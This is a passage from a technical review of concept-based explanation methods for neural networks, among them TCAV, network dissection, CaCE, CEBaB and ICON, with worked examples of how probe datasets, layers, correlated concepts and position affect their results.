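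Sheep could enter the explanation of a tree farm because they often appear alongside rows of trees in the dataset used to produce the explanation. Suppose a network outputs 1 when it detects rows of trees and 0 otherwise, and two datasets have labels for sheep but not for rows of trees. In the first dataset, rows of trees appear in 80 per cent of the photographs with sheep and 10 per cent of those without. A linear regression of the output on "sheep" alone gives sheep a weight of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. In the second, rows of trees are equally common with and without sheep, so the weight is 0. Both weights describe their datasets correctly, but adding a sheep to a photograph would not change the network's output.

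The second method was network dissection, which labels single neurons with concepts. It scores a match by dividing the overlap between a neuron's active region and a labelled region by the total area they cover, and it accepts scores above 0.04. Of the 123 neurons that matched some concept in each dataset, 60 or 69 (the paper gives both figures) received very different labels. One neuron matched "pool table" in ADE20k (0.069) and "horse" in Pascal (0.171). Another matched "tent" in ADE20k (0.042) and "bus" in Pascal (0.279).

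A neuron can respond to several things, so its names from ADE20k and Pascal might both be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each neuron on the name from the other dataset, and only 7 of the 69 neurons matched both. However, the datasets use different words for some objects. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". All nine neurons named "bus" using Pascal scored exactly 0 for "bus" in ADE20k, probably because nothing there has that label. The change from "tent" to "bus" is still striking, because network dissection picks the best match, so "autobus" scored at most 0.042 for that neuron in ADE20k, far below the 0.279 for "bus" in Pascal.

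#### Different directions for the same concept

For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets and trained one CAV for each concept on each dataset. They compared the two CAVs for each concept using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean cosine was 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees. The highest was 0.27, for "ceiling". The two CAVs for "chair" had a cosine of 0.03, although each recognised chairs well. In both datasets, a random picture with a chair ranked above a random picture without one about 90 per cent of the time.

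Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the CAVs and did not compute TCAV scores, so their result is weaker evidence about the scores than it may seem. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1), the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but give the same sensitivity. They also used the last layer before the logits, where a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. They did not compare CAVs from two halves of the same dataset, which would have shown how much of the difference was sampling noise. The two CAVs for a concept may also differ only because each classifier cancels out unrelated variation in its own photographs.

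#### Choosing a probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a probe dataset suits a network. The user resets the network's last layer and retrains it on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's predictions. The original layer would reproduce all of them, so if the retrained layer reproduces fewer, the dataset is a poor guide to what the network learned. The retrained layer matched 75.7 per cent of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with the same kind of pictures it was trained on, the figure was 89.3 per cent.

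Some researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, though they acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels. This is good advice for explaining what a network learned, but a hospital that wants to know how a classifier treats its own patients should use images of those patients, even if they differ from the training data. In either case, the explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset.

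### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is plausible only if beds are easier to learn than bedrooms. To test this, they ran labelled pictures through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier for each concept on the resulting activations. A network trained on scenes gave similar results.

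Ramaswamy and colleagues measured success with *average precision*, which is high when the pictures that the classifier ranks highest really contain the concept. This measure depends heavily on how rare the concept is. For example, a classifier might find 80 per cent of the pictures with sofas and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. If one picture in 10 has a sofa, 90 per cent of the flagged pictures contain one, but if one in 365 has a sofa, only 18 per cent do. They therefore adjusted the scores in each test to a single rarity, 1 in 365 for the scenes and 1 in 200 for a similar test on 200 bird species.

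The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For the birds, the gap was wider, with 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. They then looked at the concepts that a particular method used to explain ten randomly chosen scenes. This method, interpretable basis decomposition, splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. Three of the scenes, with the five most important concepts for each, were:

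| Scene | Score | Concepts and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself, and 36 of the 50 concepts were harder. If a classifier can hardly find sculptures in the activations, the weight for "sculpture" probably reflects that art galleries contain sculptures, not that the network recognises galleries by them. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation to be correct, though this alone is not enough.

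The comparison is not quite fair, because the network learned the scenes from its own large training set, while the linear classifiers learned the concepts from other pictures, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A class can also be easier to recognise than any concept the network uses to identify it. For example, if every bathroom has five fittings, and the network detects each of them 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and never detects them elsewhere, it will detect at least one fitting in 99 per cent of bathrooms. So a score slightly below the class's is no reason to reject a concept. A score of 0.7 per cent is a better reason for doubt, because even a concept that is one of many the network uses has to be detectable, although another kind of classifier might detect it.

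A concept that is easy to recognise can still have a misleading CAV. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 of Broden's objects on the activations of a ResNet-50. For "horse", for example, they collected 50 pictures without horses that the classifier had labelled as horses, then trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. The second classifier's training pictures contained no horses, but it could presumably use fences, fields and similar animals. Across all the objects, such classifiers recognised the original concept 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary ones and 50 per cent for guessing.

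The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary CAV represents things that merely accompany the concept. But the procedure itself produces some of the similarity, because the mistakes were pictures that scored high along the first CAV. A classifier trained to pick them out would recover part of that direction even if the first CAV represented horses perfectly. The experiment does show that good accuracy doesn't prove that a CAV is good.

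### A dataset with known concepts

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a surprising score comes from the network or from the explanation. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn pictures. Each picture has four objects at varying positions. In the standard version, the objects also vary in size and brightness, and each has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures. Each class combines two or three of these attributes, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and a picture can belong to several classes.

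Nicolson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Elements, where a network has to distinguish colours, shapes and textures to get all the classes right. Their network was 99.98 per cent accurate on new pictures, so they could work out which concepts ought to matter for each class. They used Elements and ImageNet photographs to study whether CAVs agree across layers, whether they mix in other concepts, and whether they depend on where the concept appears in the picture.

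### Layers that disagree

Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activation **a**₁ of an earlier layer into the activation **a**₂ of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs for a concept *consistent* if, for every input,

*f*(**a**₁ + **v**₁) = **a**₂ + **v**₂.

A CAV **v**₁ in an earlier layer and a CAV **v**₂ in a later one are consistent if adding **v**₁ to the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding **v**₂ to the later one. Most networks can't meet this condition, because they contain steps that replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose the earlier layer holds a single number, **v**₁ is 1, and the later layer is the result of such a step. If the number is 2, adding **v**₁ raises the result from 2 to 3. If it is −0.5, the result rises from 0 to 0.5, and if it is −3, the result stays at 0, so no single **v**₂ matches all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues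 prove that consistent CAVs exist only if *f*, the function that maps the earlier layer to the later one, is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats at intervals of **v**₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

In a ResNet-50, the measured gap between the two sides of the equation for "striped" was smaller for ordinary CAVs than for random directions. It remained above zero even when the later CAV was adjusted to minimize it.

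A user mainly wants to know whether the TCAV scores from different layers lead to the same conclusion, even if they are not exactly equal. Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers gave a concept a score on the same side of the average for random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5, and tossing a coin for each layer would give 0.27 on average. The mean was 0.87 for 96 pairs of concepts and classes in ImageNet and 0.84 for 690 pairs in Elements. Most scores therefore agree on the direction of the effect, but 14 per cent of the ImageNet pairs and 23 per cent of the Elements pairs scored 0.5 or less.

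In one of the contradictions, the score indicated that the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested, but no influence in earlier layers.

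#### What a disagreement between layers means

Differences in scores between layers may reflect real differences in what the layers encode. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that concept activation vectors (CAVs) in different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAVs for "car", the images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable parts of cars.

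This reply is right about the representations, but the same step cannot have two opposite effects on the output. Let *J* be the table of rates at which the later activation changes with the earlier one for a given picture. A tiny step along **v**₁ in the earlier layer moves the later activation along *J***v**₁. By the chain rule of calculus,

sensitivity to **v**₁ in the earlier layer = sensitivity to *J***v**₁ in the later layer.

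If "cross" raises the logit in one layer and lowers it in the next, the linear classifier has picked out different things in the two layers, and the two CAVs represent them under the same name. The network has not changed how it treats crosses between the layers, and the user still doesn't know whether crosses matter.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, found similar variation in three other convolutional networks. In GoogleNet, the scores of "striped" for "zebra" had a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.19 across layers, while those of "dotted" had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.22. In one layer, all the concepts they tested scored high. The scores varied less in a version of ResNet-50, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.06.

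Their remedy is to train a single representation of each concept from the CAVs of all layers, then translate it back into a CAV for each layer. This cut the standard deviation of the scores for "dotted" across GoogleNet's layers from 0.22 to 0.02. But the training penalises variation between layers, so the steadier scores do not show that the new CAVs are more accurate. In MobileNetV2, the new method gave "zigzagged" a mean score of 0.63 for "zebra", slightly above the 0.60 for "striped".

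### Concepts that share a direction

A CAV for one concept is *entangled* with a second concept if activations from pictures with the second concept always have a higher dot product with the CAV than activations from pictures without it. Real CAVs will rarely meet such a strict condition, so Nicolson and colleagues measured the cosine between the CAVs of different concepts instead.

Networks were trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, all red objects were triangles, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red. Measured by cosine similarity, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The CAVs for different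 colours had negative cosine similarities with each other, so the CAV for "red" partly meant "not green" and "not blue".

Entanglement affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers in the first version, but in the second "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But the network could still have relied on red. Every red object in this dataset is a triangle, so using red as evidence for a triangle would never cause a mistake. A picture of a striped red square would test this.

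The experiment also changed the pictures used to train each CAV, which came from the same version of Elements as the network's training data. In the second version, the example set for "red" therefore contained only red triangles, and a CAV trained on such pictures would probably point partly towards triangles in any network. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the network, a researcher could give both networks the same example set, with red objects of every shape. If the CAV for "red" then pointed towards triangles only in the second network, the entanglement would come from that network.

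### Where the concept appears

The activation of a convolutional layer is a grid in which each cell covers part of the picture and has the same set of detectors. A CAV has separate weights for each cell, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV *spatially dependent* if its dot product with the activation is always higher when the concept is in one place than in another.

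In a simple case, the grid has two cells, and each holds one number that measures stripes. The logit is twice the number on the left. If the example pictures have stripes on both sides, the CAV is (1, 1)/√2 and the sensitivity is 1.41. If they have stripes only on the left, the CAV is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 2. If they have stripes only on the right, the CAV is (0, 1), the sensitivity is zero, and the user concludes that the network ignores stripes.

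To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the CAV's weights in each cell and display the results as a map, which they call the CAV's *spatial norms*. When they collected examples with red objects only on the left, the largest values were on the left. When the objects could be anywhere, the average map over 30 CAVs was even, although single CAVs often had larger values in some areas by chance.

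They also used this effect to test whether a network treats parts of an image differently. In a version of Elements with the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes on the left and for triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of the right-side CAVs often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. This correctly showed that the network treated the two sides differently. With ImageNet photographs, they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the example pictures. For some classes, such as "anemone fish", this moved a concept's score from one side of the random average to the other.

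Their only test on a transformer was preliminary. They trained ViT-B16, a standard image transformer with no convolutional grid, on the version of Elements with position-dependent classes. Its scores also differed between left and right, but much less than a ResNet-50's. They could not draw the maps for ViT-B16, so a user would have to compare the scores for examples with the concept in different places.

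For users who don't want position to matter, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend classifiers that ignore position and learn from the part of the picture where the concept appears. By their measures, the resulting CAVs generally matched the intended concepts better.

### When a difference is a finding about the network

Nicolson and colleagues don't regard any of these properties as a reason to give up CAVs, and their left-right experiment supports them. They knew that the two example sets differed only in the concept's position, so a difference in the scores showed that position mattered to the network. ADE20k and Pascal differ in their subjects, camera angles, labels and much else, so when an explanation changes from one to the other, the user can't tell which difference is responsible. Rane and colleagues note that small, deliberately misleading alterations to the inputs can also change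 the scores.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks: computing CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense, and mapping the spatial norms. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and demonstrated the checks on it. The concepts were features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three possible distractions: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

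With random reference examples, the linear classifiers recognised the medical concepts with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. With both kinds of reference examples, many of the TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma. From these results alone, a user might conclude that the network works like a dermatologist.

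In the second check, however, the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels had a cosine of 0.11 when the "absent" pictures were the reference examples, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The CAV for regular vessels had a zero or negative cosine with the CAV for every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random reference examples, which suggests that the shared reference examples had caused it.

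For example, a layer might have two numbers, the first measuring whether vessels are visible and the second how regular they are. Pictures of regular vessels average (3, 1), pictures of irregular ones (3, −1) and pictures without vessels (0, 0). If each CAV is the concept's mean minus the reference examples' mean, reference examples without vessels give CAVs of (3, 1) and (3, −1). These have a cosine of 0.8 because both mostly represent visible vessels. Reference examples that mix regular and irregular vessels and average (3, 0) give CAVs of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, since one had poor accuracy and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts.

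The CAVs for the distractions were 80 to 90 per cent accurate. The map for "dark borders" showed high values mainly at the top of the picture, so the researchers retrained these CAVs on randomly flipped pictures, which improved their accuracy. The results for rulers remained inconclusive because the score suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely in one layer and less likely in another. The latter was the network's last block, which Nicolson and colleagues had excluded from their ImageNet tests because a single CAV can score only 0 or 1 there, so the contradiction may be weak evidence about the effect of rulers. Comparing photographs of the same lesions with and without a ruler would be a better test.

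## Comparisons with a known answer

Nicolson and colleagues could not determine how rulers in the images affected their melanoma network because they had little evidence besides its sensitivity scores. To judge a score, researchers need a network whose behaviour they know from other evidence. They can plant a cue in the training data and test whether the network learned to use it, generate the data with a program whose rules they wrote, or compare the network's outputs for two inputs that differ in one concept.

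### Captions written into pictures

Kim and colleagues added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers as a cue to the class, and also used these pictures to test saliency maps. In the cleanest dataset, the caption always named the class. In the others, they replaced a share of the captions with random words, so a cab might be captioned "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different share of random captions. A network trained on correct captions could learn to use the caption, the object or both, while one trained on random captions had to use the object.

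The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. A network that recognised objects should remain accurate, while one that relied on captions should fail. They then computed TCAV scores in each class for an image concept, whose examples were pictures of the class, and a caption concept, whose examples were captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

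All four networks did well on cabs without captions, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the image concept's score. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores closely match the truth.

The match is visible in their plots, but they don't measure how close it is, and four networks and two classes give only a few points to compare. The concepts were also unusually easy to tell apart, much easier than stripes and dry grass. A caption is always in the same place, and shuffling the other pixels removes all trace of the object. The image concept for "cab" was pictures of cabs, and in a network that recognises cabs from the image, a step towards such pictures should raise the cab logit almost automatically.

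Accuracy on pictures without captions is also only an approximate measure of how much the network relied on captions. A network that had learned to use both the image and the caption would do well on these pictures, but might still classify a cab as a cucumber if the caption were "cucumber". Testing the network on each picture with the right caption, a wrong one and none would have measured its reliance on captions.

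### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turn this kind of comparison into a definition. (Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, is also an author of this one.) For a network *f* and a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[ *f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1) ] − E[ *f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0) ],

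where *f*(*x*) is the probability the network gives to a class and E is the average over inputs. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that the experimenter sets the concept and leaves everything else as it was. Without it, the formula would compare inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that happen to lack it, and these may differ in many other ways. Goyal and colleagues call that simpler difference ConExp, for "conditional expectation".

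They give the example of a dataset where bicycles and cars have a correlation of 0.8. This would happen if half the photographs showed a bicycle, and cars appeared in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose a network ignores cars and gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't. Its average output is then 0.82 for photographs with a car and 0.18 for those without, so ConExp is 0.64. Editing the cars out of the photographs would not change the network's output, so the causal concept effect is 0.

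The effect depends on how the experimenter makes the change. Pasting the same car into every photograph might have a different effect from photographing the same streets with more traffic. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

#### What TCAV reported

Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could make the change directly. In one, each picture shows a red or green bar, and the network must classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. In another, they pasted an object, such as a dog, into some photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two scenes because networks confuse them, and networks did not use the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart. They varied how often the cue (the bar's color or the pasted object) appeared in each class and trained a network on each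 version. They then measured the cue's true effect by switching it in the test pictures.

| Task and cue | Share of each class with the cue | True effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
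| Scenes, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the cue's importance. This criticism is only partly fair, because the true effect is a change in probability, whereas the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities and has a neutral value of 0.5 instead of 0.

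The stronger evidence comes from networks whose answers did not depend on the cue. In another version of the bars, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red. Changing the colour did not change the network's answer, so the effect was zero, but colour had a TCAV score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the score. If the green examples came from the same data, most of them were vertical bars, and the CAV for "green" would point partly towards "vertical", much as "striped" pointed towards dry grass. With a split of 60 and 40 per cent, it would point less towards "vertical", but the TCAV score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so even a weak correlation can produce a high score.

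TCAV correctly gave colour no importance when colour and orientation were unrelated. That result may not be reliable, because Schrouff and colleagues found colour significant in two of three layers on very similar data.

Within each task in the table, TCAV never gives a network with a smaller effect a higher score than one with a larger effect. This is weak evidence that TCAV measures the effect, because ConExp, which measures only correlation, also puts the networks in the right order. A stronger correlation in the training data made the networks rely more on the cue, so any score that follows the correlation will rank them correctly. A better test is to compare networks that were trained on similar correlations but rely on the cue to different degrees. The network that ignored colour in the 90 per cent dataset and the one with an effect of 0.58 in the 99 per cent dataset come close to this,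 and both had a TCAV score of 1.0.

#### Generated pictures

Nobody can switch a concept on and off this precisely in an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a network that generates pictures from a class, a concept value and random numbers. Changing only the concept value gives a pair of pictures to compare. For the bars and the scenes, their estimated effects were within about 0.06 of the true ones. A variant that altered an existing picture was less reliable, and in one case gave an estimate of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

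The generator learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it may draw a bicycle when the user asks only for a car. Goyal and colleagues propose checking that the estimated effect is large when the concept is the class itself and close to zero when the concept is a label assigned at random. A generator that fails either check is probably wrong, but one that passes both may still add concepts the user didn't ask for.

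### Edited restaurant reviews

People can change one concept in a text more easily than in a photograph. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Workers had to change one aspect of a review (food, service, ambience or noise) to good, bad or unmentioned, and keep everything else the same. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint without changing the comments about the decor and the waiter. With the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled the aspects of each text and rated the whole review from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, most of these workers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

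Because the stars come from people, the dataset shows how much each aspect matters to human readers as well as to a network. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the stars. Changing an aspect from bad to good had these average effects, in stars:

| Aspect | Human rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
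| Ambience | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

They conclude that the network has captured the real effects. It ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but reacts to service about 45 per cent more strongly. A perfectly accurate explanation of this network would therefore exaggerate how much service matters to diners.

#### How the explanation methods ranked

For an original review *x* and its edited version *x*′, the true effect is *N*(*x*′) − *N*(*x*), where *N*(*x*) is the network's list of five probabilities for *x*, one for each star rating. An explanation method has to predict this effect without access to the edited review. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and true effects. Abraham and colleagues measured this distance by direction alone, by size alone, and by both together.

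Their simple baseline predicts what happens when the food becomes bad by finding a different review with bad food and the same values for the other three aspects, then subtracting the network's outputs for the two reviews. It beat almost every published method on both direction and size. Only two other methods, neither of them TCAV, matched the best result on any of the three measures. One removes the concept from the activations by repeatedly training linear classifiers and deleting the directions they find. The other is a surrogate that predicts the network's output from the four aspects.

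The comparison was uneven, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline and the surrogate were given the edit to expect and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV was given neither. In the adapted version of TCAV, the prediction for a review is a list of conceptual sensitivities, one for each star rating. For a review that doesn't mention the food, this list is the same whether the edit adds praise or a complaint, although the true effects are likely to be opposite. A sensitivity is also a rate of change, and the calculation doesn't account for how far an edit moves the activation.

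TCAV's poor result shows that its sensitivities are a poor guide to how the model's output changes when someone rewrites the text, which is what many users want to know. The sensitivities may still be correct as derivatives. The evidence comes from one task, predicting the sentiment of short reviews, though Abraham and colleagues also tested three other language models.

### Newer benchmarks and causal frameworks

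Human edits are expensive, and a worker who rewrites a review to criticize the food may also make the whole review angrier. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the workers with a *structural causal model*, a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. A language model turns the values of these variables into a text. To edit the text, the researchers change one variable, let the rules update the others, and have the language model write the new version. They built three datasets this way, about detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. They tested a wide range of explanation methods on five models and found considerable room for improvement.

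Letting a change spread through the rules also alters what the benchmark measures. Suppose education influences job history in the model for CVs. Improving a candidate's education then improves the job history too, and the measured effect includes both. By contrast, the workers who edited the restaurant reviews had to hold the other aspects fixed. An explanation could be right about one kind of effect and wrong about the other, so a user should know which kind a benchmark measures.

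The same issue arises for single pictures. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, connect three components: a causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concepts into pictures, and the network to be explained. They score a concept by its *probability of sufficiency*. For a picture *x* that the network labels *ŷ*, this is

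P( the label would have been *ŷ*′, had the concept been *z*′ | *x*, *ŷ* ).

The answer is a probability because changing one concept may or may not affect another. Suppose a network labels a face "old" only when the hair is grey and, under the causal model, making this young person old would turn their hair grey with a probability of 0.6. The probability of sufficiency is then 0.6. In one example, a classifier labelled a man and a woman as young. Adding glasses changed neither label, but giving the man grey hair changed his to "old".

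Such an answer is correct only if the causal model is. Bjøru and colleagues point out that nobody can determine the model's exact rules from any amount of data or verify them automatically. In their example, they took the causal links between concepts from a language model. If the user knows the rules only in part, the method can return a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The generator must also leave everything outside the list of concepts unchanged. Unlike TCAV, the framework makes its assumptions explicit, but its results are not a known answer for testing other methods.

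*Walk the Talk? (2025)* applies the comparison to explanations that language models give in words. A second language model rewrites each question to change one concept, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the first model's answers. The researchers also count how often the first model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the concepts' estimated effects and how often the explanations cite them. This measure depends on the second model changing only the intended concept, just as CEBaB depends on its workers to do so.

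### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

In the experiment with bars, TCAV attributed an effect of orientation to colour. Misattribution can also run both ways between two concepts. Rane and colleagues cite a study of celebrity photographs in which almost everyone with a beard or a necktie was a man. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and when the researchers moved a picture generator's activations along the "necktie" direction, moustaches appeared too.

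Rane and colleagues blame the habit of analysing one concept at a time. Their alternative, ICON, considers all the concepts together and works as follows:

1. *Collect.* The user labels each picture in the probe dataset with every concept and with the class, and records the activations of a layer. The program puts all these variables on the same scale.
2. *Pair.* A technique called partial least squares finds a weighted mix of the labels and a weighted mix of the layer's numbers that vary together as much as possible. The program subtracts what this pair accounts for and looks for the next. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1 per cent.
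3. *Divide.* For each pair, the program sorts the labels by their weight in the mix. It then adds them one by one to a regression that predicts the mix of the layer's numbers. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the labels before it did not explain.
4. *Add up.* A concept's importance is its total credit over all pairs, as a share of the layer's whole variance. The remainder counts as unexplained.

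The list includes the class as an alternative to the concepts, so a concept that merely accompanies the class should get little credit.

Suppose a layer has a single number that records a person's sex, and that sex and income have a correlation of 0.6 in the data. Income alone explains 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variance in this number, so a method that tests one concept at a time gives income a nonzero score. ICON enters sex first because sex has the larger weight. Sex explains all of the variance, so income correctly gets zero.

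The rule favours whichever concept comes first. If the layer's number were 0.55 × sex + 0.45 × income, with both on the same scale, the two concepts would have nearly equal influence. ICON would still give sex 84 per cent of the variance and income 16, because it assigns all the variance they share to sex. Rane and colleagues explain that there is no single correct way to assign shared variance, and that they chose this rule to reduce false positives. Under this rule, a concept with a low score may matter more than the score suggests.

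#### A simulation with 100 concepts

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues drew simple pictures of coloured shapes with a program and trained 90 small networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome from them. Of the 100 concepts they defined, 15 affected the pictures, and only two of those also affected the outcome. Of the other 85, 60 were merely correlated with one of the 15, 22 were unrelated to anything, and 3 affected only the outcome. These 85 could not influence a network given only the pictures, so their true importance was zero. For the 15, the true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing the concept in the program.

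Each method received 500 pictures and 30 of the 100 concepts. The researchers rescaled each method's scores and the true values so that each list added up to 1. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, so an error of 0.34 means that the method assigned 34 per cent of the importance to the wrong concepts. The researchers compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes and two kinds of CAV.

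| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One step before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The closest competitors were classical statistics. In the earliest of the three layers, the best of these was the share of variance that each concept explains by itself. In the other two layers, it was *partial R²*, the drop in explained variance after removing one concept from a regression on all of them.

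ICON did better mainly because correlated concepts affected it less. Linear probes gave irrelevant concepts with a correlation of 0.6 8 to 12 times as much importance as those with no correlation, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much. With all 100 concepts on the list, ICON's error in the layer before the logit stayed at about 0.20, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. ICON also needs less data. Its error levelled off at about 250 pictures, while partial *R²* needed about 5,000 to do as well in that layer.

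The comparison favours ICON in one respect, because the true answer is a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Rane and colleagues note that part of the error of the probes and CAV scores arises because they are on a different scale from the true answer.

#### Variance and effect on the output

A concept's share of a layer's variance is also different from its effect on the output. In the simulation, the 13 visible but irrelevant concepts together had 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance in the earliest of the three layers, but only 1 to 2 per cent at the logit. A perfect score for the earliest layer would therefore put most of the weight on concepts that the network later discarded. For this reason, Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept from layer to layer. At the logit, where a share of variance does describe the output, ordinary regression was slightly more accurate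 than ICON.

Even at the logit, the share depends on how common a concept is. Suppose the logit is 2*a* + 10*b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and each is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. If *a* is present in half the pictures and *b* in 1 per cent, their variances are

2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00 and 10² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99.

The two cues have almost equal shares, although *b* changes the logit five times as much whenever it appears. The shares also have no sign, so they don't show whether a cue raises or lowers the logit.

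#### Planted cues in skin-cancer pictures

Rane and colleagues then trained ten versions of VGG-16 on photographs of skin lesions, adding the microscope-lens overlay to 0 to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures in steps of 10. They measured each network's reliance on the overlay separately, by comparing its accuracy on test pictures with and without overlays. The gain in accuracy from the overlays grew from 0.2 percentage points in the network trained with 10 per cent overlays to 7.0 points in the one trained with 90 per cent. The overlay's share of the importance that ICON assigned to the listed variables at the logits rose from about zero in the network trained without overlays to 43 per cent. This is good evidence that ICON detects a cue that a network has learned.

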